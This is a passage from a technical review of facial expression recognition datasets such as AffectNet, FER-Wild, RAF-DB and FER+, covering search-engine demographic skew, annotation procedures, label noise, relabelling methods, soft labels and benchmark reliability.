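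Ulloa and colleagues found a similar shift with "intelligent". On Google, the share of men rose from about half for "person" to about 70% for "intelligent person". A plain query that returns an even gender split therefore won't necessarily do so once an adjective is added, and every emotion query contains an adjective.

Searching by occupation also skews the gender balance of the images, which matters for ExpW. Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google results for each occupation in July 2013, the year FER2013 appeared. They compared the results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics and found that an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would have about 45% women in its pictures. They also found some evidence that the results slightly exaggerated stereotypes, making a mostly male occupation look even more male.

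In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They took 3,495 occupations and social roles from WordNet, such as "doctor", "neighbour" and "friend", and collected the top 100 Google images for each in August 2020. Three people judged the gender of each face. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the categories averaged 0.14, or about 57% men. A comparable measure based on the text of news articles averaged only 0.03. For the 685 occupations they could match with official statistics, the images averaged 0.15 and the real workforce 0.08.

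Their most relevant result for FER datasets is that women remained underrepresented even in a further set of searches that named the gender, such as "female doctor". Equal numbers of "female" and "male" phrases apparently don't guarantee equal numbers of female and male faces, so the hypothetical example's assumption that the engine always gets the gender right is generous.

Image searches may show men and women differently even when they return equal numbers of each. When Ulloa and colleagues searched for "man" and "woman" on Google and Bing, the pictures of women showed more of the body, so the face filled a smaller part of the figure. The difference was small on Google and larger on Bing. If the pictures are otherwise alike, a face cropped from one that shows more of the body has fewer pixels, so a dataset built from these searches could have less detailed faces for women.

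Age and gender interact in a similar way. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed 1.4 million images and videos from the web and found that women looked younger than men, especially in high-status occupations. AffectNet's four example queries fit this pattern, with a "girl" and a "young lady" but no young man. But four queries out of 362 are too few to show whether the full list does.

Some of the skew may come from what people want to see. In another experiment, Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose a picture to represent an occupation in a business presentation. Participants were more likely to choose someone of the gender more common in that occupation, even after controlling for how professional or attractive the person looked. The native speakers who judged AffectNet's search results may have had similar preferences about what an angry man or a joyful girl should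 look like.

### Keeping or dropping the group words

Dataset makers who leave group words out of their queries get the search engine's defaults, while those who include them bring in whatever the web associates with "Spanish man" or "young lady". Ordinary users have the same problem. Gleason and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to use a gender or ethnicity word when refining a search than when starting one, and that Black participants were much more likely than others to add the word "Black". Some users may need these words to find pictures of people like themselves.

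The case for keeping age and ethnicity words is the strongest, because default results were heavily skewed by age and skin tone, and a dataset built on them would have few old or dark-skinned faces. Google's default results were fairly balanced by gender in the more recent audits, so a gender word may now add little there, though it would still have helped on Bing in 2021. However, the audits covered gender stereotypes much more than those attached to an "angry Black man" or a "sad old woman", so the side effects of age and ethnicity words are less clear than those of gender words.

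Searching in other languages avoids part of the problem. A Farsi query for an angry man should find many Iranian faces without the word "Iranian", and it finds pictures that Farsi speakers chose, often of people from their own countries. AffectNet used queries in five languages besides English, but none in Chinese, Hindi, Japanese or any language that originated in sub-Saharan Africa. Mollahosseini and colleagues considered Baidu and the Russian search engine Yandex, but found that they either returned too few suitable faces or had no interface for automatic searches.

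It seems better to keep the demographic words in the queries, store the complete query with each image, and count the groups separately within each emotion class once the labels are final. The words are then used only to find images, and nobody has to rely on them to determine the gender, age or ethnicity of the person shown.

A controlled comparison would show how gender, age and ethnicity words affect the search results. Researchers would send the same emotion words to the same engine on the same day, once alone and once with each group word. Annotators who did not know the query would label the cropped faces, and a separate group would judge apparent age, gender and ethnicity. If the group words mainly add variety, the images collected with them should show a wider range of people, with similar hit rates for each group. If the words bring in stereotypes, both the hit rates and the expressions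 should differ between groups. Coding the action units would show, for example, whether "angry man" returns more bared teeth than "angry woman".

Part of this comparison may need no new downloads, because Mollahosseini and colleagues stored the intended gender for each FER-Wild query that had one. They reported hit rates for each emotion but did not separate queries for men from queries for women. Annotators received about 4,000 images per emotion. If 1,000 of the anger images came from queries for men and 1,000 from queries for women, the gap in the hypothetical example, 20% against 10%, would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

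## How a retrieved image gets its label

The same group at the University of Denver built FER-Wild and AffectNet using almost the same procedure, and published figures for most of the steps between a search result and a labelled face.

### From web address to annotation screen

For AffectNet, the searches produced about 1.8 million distinct web addresses. Mollahosseini and colleagues kept only the images in which software could find at least one face and place 66 landmark points on it, which left a little over a million.

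Landmarks help later users align the faces before training a model, but they also act as a filter. The landmark software is more likely to fail on a face turned far to one side or hidden behind a hand, so a picture of someone sobbing into their hands was probably rejected before any annotator saw it. In a sample of 50,000 AffectNet faces, Microsoft's software found a covered mouth in only about 1% and covered eyes in about 0.5%. There are no such figures for the rejected pictures, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed to these low rates.

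Annotators still rejected nearly one in five pictures as "Non-face", a category that included drawings, faces with a watermark across them and boxes in the wrong place. It also included faces distorted beyond a natural shape, even if the annotator could tell the expression.

The team hired 12 full-time and part-time annotators instead of using crowd workers, whose work varies in quality and who might not understand valence and arousal. The annotators received a tutorial with definitions and examples, then attended three training sessions in which they labelled 200 images and went over the results. Supervisors continued to give feedback when annotators were unsure about an image.

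The 450,000 images come to about 37,500 per annotator. Since most images had only one annotator, a personal habit such as reading pressed lips as anger could affect thousands of labels without anyone noticing. Because of this weakness, 13 people later relabelled difficult faces, as *Label Quality in AffectNet* describes.

AffectNet's annotation program drew a box around one face in each picture, and the annotator chose one of eleven categories: the six basic emotions, neutral, contempt, "None", "Uncertain" or "Non-face". Intensity did not matter, so a faint smile and loud laughter both counted as happy. FER-Wild used the same categories without contempt. Because AffectNet's annotators saw the face within a larger picture, they could apparently see some of the surroundings, such as a wedding dress or a coffin. A model trained on the cropped face does not get that information.

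The annotators did not know which query had found each picture, so their labels are a fair test of how often the searches returned the intended emotion.

### How often the searches worked

The table gives the hit rate for each query emotion, along with the share of its results that annotators labelled happy.

| Query emotion | FER-Wild: hit rate | FER-Wild: labelled happy | AffectNet: hit rate | AffectNet: labelled happy |
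|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 68% | 68% | 49% | 49% |
| Sadness | 42% | 17% | 16% | 27% |
| Anger | 31% | 22% | 12% | 30% |
| Surprise | 20% | 28% | 16% | 30% |
| Fear | 18% | 19% | 4% | 29% |
| Disgust | 13% | 27% | 2.7% | 33% |
| Contempt | – | – | 2.4% | 30% |

In AffectNet, annotators labelled a third of the images from searches for disgust as happy, and they chose anger more than twice as often as disgust. Searches for surprise returned a slightly higher share of faces labelled fearful (4.2%) than searches for fear did (4.0%).

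The AffectNet figures fit the explanation by Mollahosseini and colleagues that people prefer to publish happy pictures. Whichever of the other six emotions the team searched for, between 27% and 33% of the results were happy and between 14% and 20% were neutral. The search engines seem to have returned much the same mix of ordinary web photos each time, with a few relevant faces added. The team did not report a search without an emotion word, which would have shown what that mix contains.

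The hit rate also depends on the annotators. A person's friends might recognise a slightly wrinkled nose as disgust, while a stranger who sees a single photo might call it anger or neutral. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that the search engine returned the wrong pictures.

FER-Wild's hit rates are higher for every emotion, probably for several reasons. Its makers took at most 200 results per query from each search engine, whereas the AffectNet team collected 1.8 million addresses, an average of 480 per query from each engine. Results further down the list are likely to be less relevant. The AffectNet team also filtered out popular stock photo websites, which have many pictures of obvious emotions. The way the FER-Wild team settled disagreements also raised its hit rates, as explained below.

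### Too many happy faces

Low hit rates lead to *class imbalance*, where some categories have far more images than others. The FER-Wild team gave annotators about 4,000 images per query emotion but ended up with 7,130 happy faces and only 702 disgusted ones. About 60% of the happy faces came from searches for other emotions.

The imbalance is larger in AffectNet. Fard, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), who revised the dataset in *AffectNet+*, list 287,651 training images with one of the eight expression labels. Of these, 134,415 are labelled happy, 3,803 disgusted and 3,750 contemptuous. A model that called every face happy would be right for 47% of these images.

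Mollahosseini and colleagues tested how much this imbalance matters. They first trained a neural network on the images in their original proportions. It reached 72% accuracy on a test set with a similar imbalance, but only 54% when they sampled the same number of test images from each category. Its F1 score for contempt was 0.08 out of 1.

They then changed the training so that mistakes on rare categories counted for more. Accuracy fell to 64% on the imbalanced test set but rose to 63% on the balanced one. The F1 score for contempt rose to 0.27 on the imbalanced set and 0.59 on the balanced one. Copying the rare images until every category was the same size worked less well, because the network learned the repeated images too closely and did worse on new ones.

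Developers still have to make this choice. *LaCoVL-FER* (2026), for example, describes a model trained with balanced sampling to offset AffectNet's imbalance. Such methods stop a model from ignoring disgust, but they cannot add variety to the 3,803 examples available.

### How often two annotators agreed

To measure agreement, the AffectNet team had two people independently label the same 36,000 images. They chose the same category for 60.7% of them. In FER-Wild, two people labelled all 24,000 images and agreed on 63.7%.

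Agreement between annotators in AffectNet varied greatly by category. When one annotator chose happy, the other did so in 80% of cases. They agreed in 61% to 70% of cases for the other basic emotions and contempt, but in only 51% for neutral and 10% for "None". Among the emotions, annotators most often confused fear with surprise and disgust with anger. When one chose fear, the other chose surprise 15% of the time, and when one chose disgust, the other chose anger 13% of the time.

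Annotators' low agreement on neutral faces affects many images, because neutral is AffectNet's second-largest expression category. Annotators who disagreed about a neutral face mostly chose "None", sadness or happiness, so they seem to have had difficulty deciding when a slight expression is strong enough to count.

Some of the 60.7% agreement would have occurred by chance. If two annotators had picked categories at random in the proportions found in the whole dataset, they would have agreed on about 19% of images. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This slightly overstates agreement about emotions, because some of it comes from the "Non-face" category, where annotators agreed 84% of the time.

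Low agreement between people also makes it hard to say how accurate a model could be. *Semantic Neighborhood-Aware Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) reports 65.4% agreement between annotators for the six basic emotions and neutral, and suggests that this might be the highest accuracy a model can reach on AffectNet. This figure is the unweighted average of the seven agreement rates. It includes, as disagreements, cases where the other annotator chose contempt, "None", "Uncertain" or "Non-face", which a seven-category model cannot choose. Without those cases, the average is about 73%.

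A model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other. Suppose 80% of people would call a certain face happy and 20% would call it neutral. Two randomly chosen annotators then agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), but a model that always answers "happy" matches a random annotator 80% of the time. Disagreement still lowers scores, because a model cannot predict which faces a particular annotator will label unusually. The seven-category AffectNet results from 2022 to 2024 that Fard and colleagues list are all between 61% and 68%.

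### Settling disagreements

When an AffectNet image had two conflicting labels, the team kept the one that matched the query emotion, as with FER-Wild. If neither matched, the team picked one at random.

Suppose a search for "furious young lady" returned a face that one annotator called sad and the other angry. The label would be anger. If the annotators had chosen sad and neutral, the image could have received either label.

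According to Mollahosseini and colleagues, the query settled 29.5% of the disagreements. In AffectNet's doubly labelled set, annotators disagreed on 39.3% of the images, so the shares of all labels settled by the query and by a random draw were

$$0.393 \times 0.295 \approx 12\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.393 \times 0.705 \approx 28\%.$$

The same calculation for FER-Wild gives about 11% and 26%.

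Using the query this way is defensible because something on the web page connected the picture with anger and one trained annotator independently saw anger in it, which is better evidence than a random choice. However, the label then depends on the query, even though the annotators did not know it. A link between a group and an emotion in the search results can therefore influence the final labels of the faces that are hardest to read.

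The rule also makes the searches look more successful. FER-Wild's hit rates average 32% across the six emotions, and about a third of those hits had only one annotator's support. If the team had settled every disagreement at random, the average would have been about 27%, still well above AffectNet's 17% for the same emotions. The rule therefore explains only part of the difference between the datasets.

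In AffectNet, disgust makes up 2.7% of the doubly labelled images but only about 1% of the rest, and fear and contempt are also more than twice as common among the doubly labelled images. Favouring the query emotion when choosing labels would have this effect, but compared with a random draw, it would have changed only about 2,100 labels, roughly half the number needed to explain the extra negative and surprised faces. The doubly labelled images may therefore not be quite the random sample that Mollahosseini and colleagues describe.

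These calculations depend on the 29.5% figure, which there is some reason to doubt. Mollahosseini and colleagues had reported the same percentage for FER-Wild a year earlier, although the overall agreement was different. This may be a coincidence, or the number may have been carried over by mistake.

Fard and colleagues, from the same laboratory, also describe the doubly labelled set differently. They report that 25 annotators worked on it and that about 10% of the images had three to five labels. A majority vote decided the category, and a tied image took the emotion in the search query that had retrieved it. Their example of a tie is one annotator choosing happy and the other surprise. Taken literally, their rule would label that face angry if a search for anger had retrieved it, although neither annotator chose that label.

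### Which images benchmark scores use

The doubly labelled images were meant to be AffectNet's test set, but the team never released them. *Local Learning with Deep and Handcrafted Features for Facial Expression Recognition* (2018) explains that researchers therefore report results on the validation set, which has 500 images per category (4,000 in total, or 3,500 if the contempt category is left out). The review by Georgiou and colleagues still gives AffectNet scores on this set.

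The class counts confirm that the public files contain none of the doubly labelled images. AffectNet has 318,969 faces with an expression label, of which 291,651 are in the public training and validation sets. The remaining 27,318 are exactly the number of expression-labelled faces in the unreleased set. The tie-break rule therefore has no direct effect on published AffectNet scores, which are measured against labels that were each chosen by one person.

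In FER-Wild, by contrast, the rule affected both the training and the test images. The 82% accuracy that Mollahosseini and colleagues reported for their best model partly measures how well it reproduced labels chosen by the search query or at random.

Mollahosseini and colleagues intended AffectNet's validation set for adjusting a model's settings, not for final scores. If developers try many versions of a model on these images and report the best result, that score will probably be somewhat higher than the same model would get on new images from the same source.

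### Valence and arousal depend on the category

AffectNet's annotators rated valence and arousal by clicking a point in a circle, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. The program tied these scores to the chosen category, so they are not an independent description of the face.

Each emotion had a preset region in the circle. For happiness, valence had to be above 0 and arousal between −0.2 and 0.5. A click outside the region brought up a warning, for example if an annotator labelled a screaming football fan happy and then clicked on an arousal of 0.8. Annotators could keep their choice if they were confident, and the program marked the image for review.

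The warnings caught mistakes, such as a strongly negative score for a smiling face, but they probably also led annotators to move their scores towards the expected region. When two annotators agreed on the category, the root mean square difference between their valence scores was 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1. Over all images with two scores, it was 0.34, which implies roughly 0.5 when the annotators chose different categories.

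The link between category labels and valence scores is partly natural, because an annotator who mistakes a grimace for a smile will get both wrong. The valence scores therefore can't serve as an independent check on the category labels. A model that predicts "happy" and a positive valence for the same face has learned both from a single annotator's impression.

### Forty votes per picture

For RAF-DB, Li and colleagues focused on collecting more labels per image. They recruited 315 students and university staff, gave them a one-hour tutorial on the psychology of emotion, and had them label randomly assigned pictures on a website. This produced 1.2 million labels, about 40 per image. Annotators had to choose the most apparent of seven categories, with no "None" or "Uncertain" option.

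An algorithm then estimated how reliable each annotator was. It assumed that annotator $i$ labels image $j$ correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the annotator's reliability and $1/\beta_j$ is the image's difficulty. The algorithm started with the majority vote for each image and estimated each annotator's reliability from those labels. It then recalculated the likely labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeated both steps until the results settled. Li and colleagues kept the labels of 285 annotators.

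This method is good at finding people who click carelessly. But nobody knows the true answer for any image, so the method rates annotators as reliable when they agree with the others. A careful annotator who reads certain faces differently from the majority would also get a low score.

Li and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.966 for the labels. This measure of consistency has a maximum of 1, but it rises with the number of raters. With 40 raters, an average correlation of only about 0.4 between any two of them would produce an alpha this high. The combined vote is therefore stable, but individual raters may still have disagreed a good deal.

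The votes were also used to decide which faces were labelled with a single emotion. A category counted as valid if its weighted votes were above the average for the seven categories. With 40 equally weighted votes, the average is 5.7, so a face with 22 votes for surprise, 14 for happiness and 4 for neutral would be labelled "happily surprised". A face with 30 votes for happiness and 5 each for neutral and surprise would be labelled happy. In principle, 10 votes for fear and 5 for each of the other categories would also give a single label, fear, although three quarters of the annotators had chosen another category.

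Having more people label each image makes the labels more consistent, but it does not correct an uneven mix of expressions. RAF-DB's single-label images include 5,957 happy faces and only 355 frightened ones, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

*Faces or Models?* (2026) notes that most research uses only this single-label part of RAF-DB. This helps explain why the same model can get very different scores on RAF-DB and AffectNet. In the list by Fard and colleagues, a 2024 model by Tao and Duan reaches 92% on RAF-DB but 67% on seven-category AffectNet. RAF-DB's labels are more consistent, and its test leaves out most of the faces its annotators disagreed on. The mix of emotions also matters, because happy faces, usually the easiest to recognise, make up 39% of RAF-DB's single-label images but only about 14% of AffectNet's test images.

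## How many labels are wrong and what has been done about it

Some labels in scraped datasets are clearly wrong. The picture may be a cartoon or a block of text, the face box may surround a bystander instead of the angry man the label describes, or a broad grin may be labelled "sad". Other labels are open to dispute. One person sees fear in raised brows and an open mouth, another sees surprise, and the cropped picture gives no way to decide between them. According to Georgiou and colleagues, labels vary with the annotator, the culture, the visible surroundings and the list of categories. Careful checking can remove clear errors such as cartoons, but it cannot resolve every dispute because some faces have no single right label.

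Mejia-Escobar, Cazorla and Martinez-Martin (2023), in *Towards a Better Performance in Facial Expression Recognition*, found obvious errors in all seven categories of FER2013 and AffectNet, including images of drawings, text, sleeping people and faces too dark to see. They trained a network on each dataset and looked through the images whose labels it failed to predict. This method finds errors quickly but does not show how common they are, and it misses any error the network has learned to repeat.

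### An estimate from annotator agreement

AffectNet's paired annotators agreed on 60.7% of images, choosing from $k = 11$ categories. Suppose that every image has one right category, that each annotator finds it with probability $a$, and that mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the ten wrong categories. Two annotators then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

$$a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{k-1} = 0.607.$$

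The solution is $a \approx 0.78$, so about 22% of the labels chosen by a single person would be wrong, or roughly 100,000 in a set of 450,000.

None of these assumptions holds exactly. Mistakes are not evenly spread, since annotators confuse fear mostly with surprise. If annotators only ever chose one wrong label for each image, $a$ would be 0.73. Mistakes are not independent either, because the annotators had the same training and looked at the same misleading picture. Accuracy must also differ between images, since agreement was 80% for happy faces and 10% for "None". For all three reasons, the true accuracy is probably below 0.78.

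The assumption that every image has one right category, by contrast, makes the estimate of errors too high. If 70% of people would call a face surprised and 30% would call it frightened, the formula counts the 30% as mistaken. The 22% is therefore a rough estimate of label noise, the share of labels that a trusted procedure would change. The share of plain errors is probably much smaller.

### Asking more people

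Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues relabelled all of FER2013 in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016). For each face, ten crowd workers each chose one of eight emotions, the original seven categories plus contempt. The new version, FER+, also has categories for "unknown" and "not a face". *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) used these two categories to exclude images that the workers could not judge.

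Barsoum and colleagues first stopped collecting labels for an image once two workers agreed, but the results were poor. They later tested how many workers were needed, using 10,000 images labelled by ten workers each, and treated the majority label as correct. The majority of three workers matched it for only 46% of images, the majority of five for about 67%, and the majority of seven for over 80%. The match must reach 100% at ten workers, because the majority is then compared with itself, so the figures measure how stable the labels are, not whether they are right. They still give reason to doubt AffectNet's labels, because most of its images have only one.

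Ten labels per image are not especially expensive. Barsoum and colleagues give a typical price of 1 to 2 US cents per label, so labelling FER2013's 35,887 images this way would cost about $3,600 to $7,200.

They print examples of labels that changed but do not report how many did. Accuracy scores give an indirect idea of how much the relabelling mattered. In *Label Quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven cite 70.2% for FER2013 and 89.8% for FER+. The two datasets contain the same pictures, so the labels probably account for much of the gap, although the models also differed. Despite the high overall score, results for rare emotions were weak. The best network that Barsoum and colleagues trained recognised 94% of happy faces, but only 26% of disgusted faces and 4% of contemptuous ones. Judging by the percentages, it recognised about 5 of 19 disgusted faces and 1 of 24 contemptuous ones.

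In 2021, Kim and Wallraven had 13 people recruited at Korea University each relabel 800 AffectNet images. A trained annotator had picked the images, 100 from each of eight categories, because they were confusing. Of the 10,400 votes, 83.25% differed from the original label. Random choices would have differed 87.5% of the time, so the original labels for these images predicted the new votes barely better than chance. The participants chose neutral and happy far more often than the original annotators had, and contempt, fear, sadness and disgust less often.

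The 800 images were chosen for being confusing and make up less than 0.3% of the training set, so this result is not an error rate for AffectNet. The participants also did not agree closely on categories such as anger and disgust, though they agreed more on valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a face looks. The average correlation between participants was 0.55 for category votes and 0.87 for valence ratings.

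### Relabelling by software

Collecting ten votes for each of AffectNet's labelled faces would take about three million judgments, so some researchers have used software to relabel images instead. Mejia-Escobar and colleagues trained a network, kept only the images whose labels it predicted correctly, retrained it on those, and continued for five rounds. They then used the final network to relabel every image in the original dataset. When they retrained the same network design on the new labels, accuracy rose by 20 points to 86.7% on FER2013 and by 40 points to 89.2% on AffectNet.

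These scores measure agreement with labels that a network assigned. If the final network misclassified frightened faces as surprised, those faces would now have the wrong label, and the next network would score well by repeating the mistake. FER2013's fear category shrank and its neutral category grew, which could be a correction or an error of this kind.

Mejia-Escobar and colleagues also describe an earlier cleaning by Mazen and colleagues, who deleted non-faces, text and profile views from FER2013, relabelled other images with a network, and generated artificial faces for the rare categories. Accuracy rose from 64% on the original dataset to 91.8% on the new one. Deleting non-faces is easy to defend, but these two figures cannot separate improvement in the model from a test that became easier. A fairer comparison would use the same test images before and after, labelled by several people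 who had no part in the cleaning.

Software can also help identify categories whose labels need checking. *Mapping Bias* (Vedantham, Chouti and colleagues, 2025) used two existing models to estimate valence and arousal for AffectNet's faces. The estimates for faces labelled as fear were far from the values that psychological theory assigns to fear, while those for anger were a closer match. Many fear labels may be wrong, or the two models may estimate valence and arousal poorly for frightened faces.

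Multimodal language models have not yet solved the problem. *FEALLM* (2025) reports that labels generated with GPT or existing toolkits are often unreliable, and instead uses 16,227 images from Aff-Wild2, a dataset labelled by several experts. Relabelling also cannot add faces that nobody collected. Disgust still makes up only 4.7% of the examples in UniFER-CoT-230K, a training set for multimodal language models described in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

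### Training with a noise matrix

Another approach is to leave the wrong labels in place and tell the training algorithm how often they are wrong. A *noise matrix* $T$ contains the probability of each recorded label given the true one:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded label } j \mid \text{true label } i).$$

FER-Wild's annotations can be used to estimate such a matrix for raw search results, where each image's label is the emotion searched for. If the searches contribute equal numbers of images and the annotators are right, a happy face has a 38% chance of coming from a search for happiness and a 15% chance of coming from a search for disgust. A disgusted face has a 73% chance of coming from a search for disgust, even though only 13% of that search's results show disgust. Since nobody searched for neutral faces, every neutral face has a wrong label.

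The matrix can be combined with the network's own prediction. For an image $x$ with recorded label $j$, the probability of true label $i$ is

$$P(i \mid x, j) = \frac{P(i \mid x)\,T_{ij}}{\sum_m P(m \mid x)\,T_{mj}}.$$

Suppose a search for disgust returns a face that the network rates as 90% likely to be happy and 10% likely to be disgusted. With the values above, the combined estimate is about 65% happy and 35% disgusted. The network then trains on this estimate instead of the label "disgust". The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true emotion, so it cannot allow for smiling politicians being more likely than smiling toddlers to turn up in a search for disgust.

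Mollahosseini and colleagues tested a version of this method on FER-Wild, using AlexNet, a well-known network design from 2012, and a smaller network of their own. They trained each network once on hand-labelled images alone, once on those images plus 60,000 unchecked search results (10,000 for each basic emotion), and once on the same mixture with noise modelling. They tested every version on 2,926 hand-labelled images.

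| Training data | AlexNet | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled images only | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| With unchecked web images added | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| With web images and noise modelling | 81.7% | 76.5% |

Adding the web images without noise modelling lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 13 points. Noise modelling recovered all but 0.4 points of the loss, so the result was no better than leaving the web images out. The 0.4 points is about 13 test images, too few to matter. The smaller network gained 1.4 points but still did worse than AlexNet trained on the hand-labelled images alone.

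The web images changed which faces AlexNet recognised. With noise modelling, its accuracy rose from 58% to 69% for disgust and from 73% to 84% for sadness, but fell from 79% to 65% for neutral. Part of the gain for sadness came from applying that label more often, since the share of neutral faces labelled sad doubled from 10% to 20%. Average accuracy across the seven categories, weighted equally, rose only from 73.3% to 74.3%.

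The 60,000 extra images made AlexNet somewhat better at recognizing a few rare emotions but worse at recognizing neutral faces. A team that could pay annotators would probably have done better to have them check more of the search results by hand. Newer networks might learn more from the same images, but about two thirds of the search labels would still be wrong.

### Soft labels

A *soft label* keeps the distribution of votes. If six of ten people call a face surprised and four call it frightened, a conventional dataset records only "surprise", whereas a soft label records 0.6 for surprise and 0.4 for fear. During training, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy

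$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of votes for category $k$ and $q_k$ is the network's predicted probability. The loss is smallest when the two match, so the network learns to give divided answers for faces that divide people. With a majority label, the same formula pushes the prediction for surprise towards 100%.

Barsoum and colleagues compared soft labels with three other ways of using the ten votes: training on the majority label, accepting any emotion with more than 30% of the votes, and drawing a label at random from the votes each time an image came up in training. They trained each version five times. Soft labels and random drawing both beat the majority label by a little over one point. However, the test counted only the majority emotion as correct, so it did not measure how well each version predicted disagreement among people.

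Few AffectNet images have more than one label, so later researchers calculated soft labels instead of collecting votes. Fard and colleagues trained networks on most of the 36,000 or so images that several annotators had labelled, then used the networks to score every public image for each of eight emotions. For 67.5% of the training images, the top-scoring emotion matched the human label. For another 20.0%, the human label ranked second or third, and for the remaining 12.5% (about 36,000 images), it ranked lower. This last group is a sensible place to look for wrong labels, but it also contains faces that the networks misread.

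Six students compared the two kinds of label and preferred the soft label in 65% of cases and the original in 22%. This is weak support for soft labels, because a list of eight scores is much less likely than a single word to miss the right emotion completely. When the team repeated questions, the students gave the same answer about 80% of the time, so some of the noise in labels comes from people changing their minds.

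In *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026) used AffectNet's valence and arousal scores instead. A 1977 psychological study had placed 151 emotion words on scales for valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). Cardia Neto and colleagues estimated the missing dominance score for each face, then calculated how well the face's position fitted each emotion. To check the results, they had 22 people rate 126 images with a slider for each emotion. The average distributions from the ratings and the method were similar, although people saw more fear and contempt and fewer neutral faces. The method probably carries over some of the original mistakes, because AffectNet's valence and arousal scores depended on the chosen category.

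Soft labels work best for ambiguous faces. They do not help when annotators share a mistake, since ten people who all misread a squint as anger produce a label of 100% anger. Ten votes are also a small sample, so a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 points. When the vote is split, the face may show a mixture of emotions, such as surprise and fear, or it may show one emotion that people read differently. Barsoum and colleagues let each worker choose only the dominant emotion, so the votes do not distinguish between these two cases.

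### What benchmark scores mean

Scores on AffectNet have risen slowly. Cardia Neto and colleagues list six methods from 2020 to 2025 with eight-category scores between 60.2% and 63.8%, the highest from a network called POSTER++. Kim and Wallraven had already reached 59.3% in 2021 with ResNet-50, a standard network not designed for faces.

If the estimate of 22% label noise also holds for the validation images, a model that always found the right emotion would score about 78%. Models therefore seem to have some room to improve on these scores, though perhaps not much. The 60.7% agreement between annotators is close to these scores but does not limit them, and it covers eleven categories.

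The 2013 contest winner scored 71.2% on FER2013, above the human accuracy of 65 ± 5% that Barsoum and colleagues cite. The network had trained on 28,709 examples of how FER2013's makers used their categories, including their mistakes, so its higher score does not mean that it could recognise expressions better than people do. Later scores are hard to rank because several of the highest, such as the 86.7% and 91.8% above, come from changed versions of the dataset.

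A one-point gain on AffectNet's validation set means 40 more correct answers out of 4,000 images. At a score of 64%, the margin of error from the choice of images alone is about 1.5 points either way. This margin is smaller when two models are compared on the same images, but scores also depend on the training run. Kim and Wallraven's network scored 59.3% at its best and 53.2% at the end of the same run, so the choice of when to stop training changed the score by six points, more than the gap between the network and POSTER++.

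A small gain in accuracy can come from better recognition, chance, or copying the annotators' habits more closely. Training each model several times would show how much of the gain is due to chance. Testing it on faces labelled by different people would show how much depends on the original annotators.

### The case for large, noisy datasets

The best defence of scraped datasets is still a comparison of 24 datasets by Gaya-Morey and colleagues. Models trained on AffectNet and FER2013 had the highest average F1 scores on the other datasets, at 0.61 and 0.50. Models trained on RAF-DB, which has about forty votes per image, scored 0.46, about the same as those trained on the best laboratory datasets. Gaya-Morey and colleagues advise developers who want a model to generalise to put size before quality.

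Shared labelling mistakes cannot explain all of this. In laboratory datasets such as KDEF and RaFD, the label is the expression the performer was asked to make, so it doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion. On both, models trained on AffectNet achieved more than 90% of the score of models trained on the dataset itself.

Models trained on AffectNet also scored lower on AffectNet itself (0.56) than on the other datasets (0.61). AffectNet's images may be harder, but the result also fits the idea that wrong labels do more harm in a test than in training. If most faces labelled angry are angry and the rest are a random mixture, a network with enough examples can still learn what anger usually looks like. In a test, every wrong label counts against a model that gives the right answer. Systematic labelling mistakes do more harm in training than random ones, because the network learns the mistakes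 too, and learns them more thoroughly with more examples.

AffectNet was also by far the largest dataset, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from the other advantages of web images. Training on 5,000 random AffectNet images, about as many as KDEF has, would show how much the variety of faces and lighting contributes on its own. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also warn that the web datasets may share some pictures, which would inflate scores when a model is trained on one and tested on another.

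FER-Wild's unchecked search results were far noisier than AffectNet's labels, so the benefit of a large training set probably depends on someone having looked at each image at least once. Extra labels per image are most useful in the test set, because errors there distort every published score. At the prices Barsoum and colleagues quoted in 2016, ten new labels for each of AffectNet's 4,000 validation images would cost $400 to $800.

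## Who is pictured, and which groups are tied to which emotions

A dataset with accurate labels can still be unbalanced, for example if most of the faces are white or most of the angry ones are men. Such imbalances are hard to measure because scraped datasets rarely record gender, age or race. Researchers therefore use a separate program to estimate these attributes from the faces, and count the results.

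### Measuring the two kinds of bias

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, compared 17 ways of measuring demographic bias and found that many of them rank datasets in much the same order. For representational bias, they recommend a measure that ecologists use to count species. If $p_g$ is the share of images showing group $g$, the effective number of groups is

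$$\exp\Big(-\sum_g p_g \ln p_g\Big).$$

The value is 2 for two groups of equal size, about 1.4 if one group has 90% of the images and the other 10%, and 1 if everyone belongs to the same group. A small group therefore raises the value, but much less than a large one does.

For stereotypical bias, they recommend Cramér's V. The calculation starts from the number of images each combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated. If half of all faces are women, for example, half of the angry faces should be women too. The measure then adds up the squared gaps between the real counts and these expected counts:

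$$\chi^2=\sum_g\sum_y\frac{(n_{gy}-n_g n_y/n)^2}{n_g n_y/n},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(G-1,\;Y-1)}}.$$

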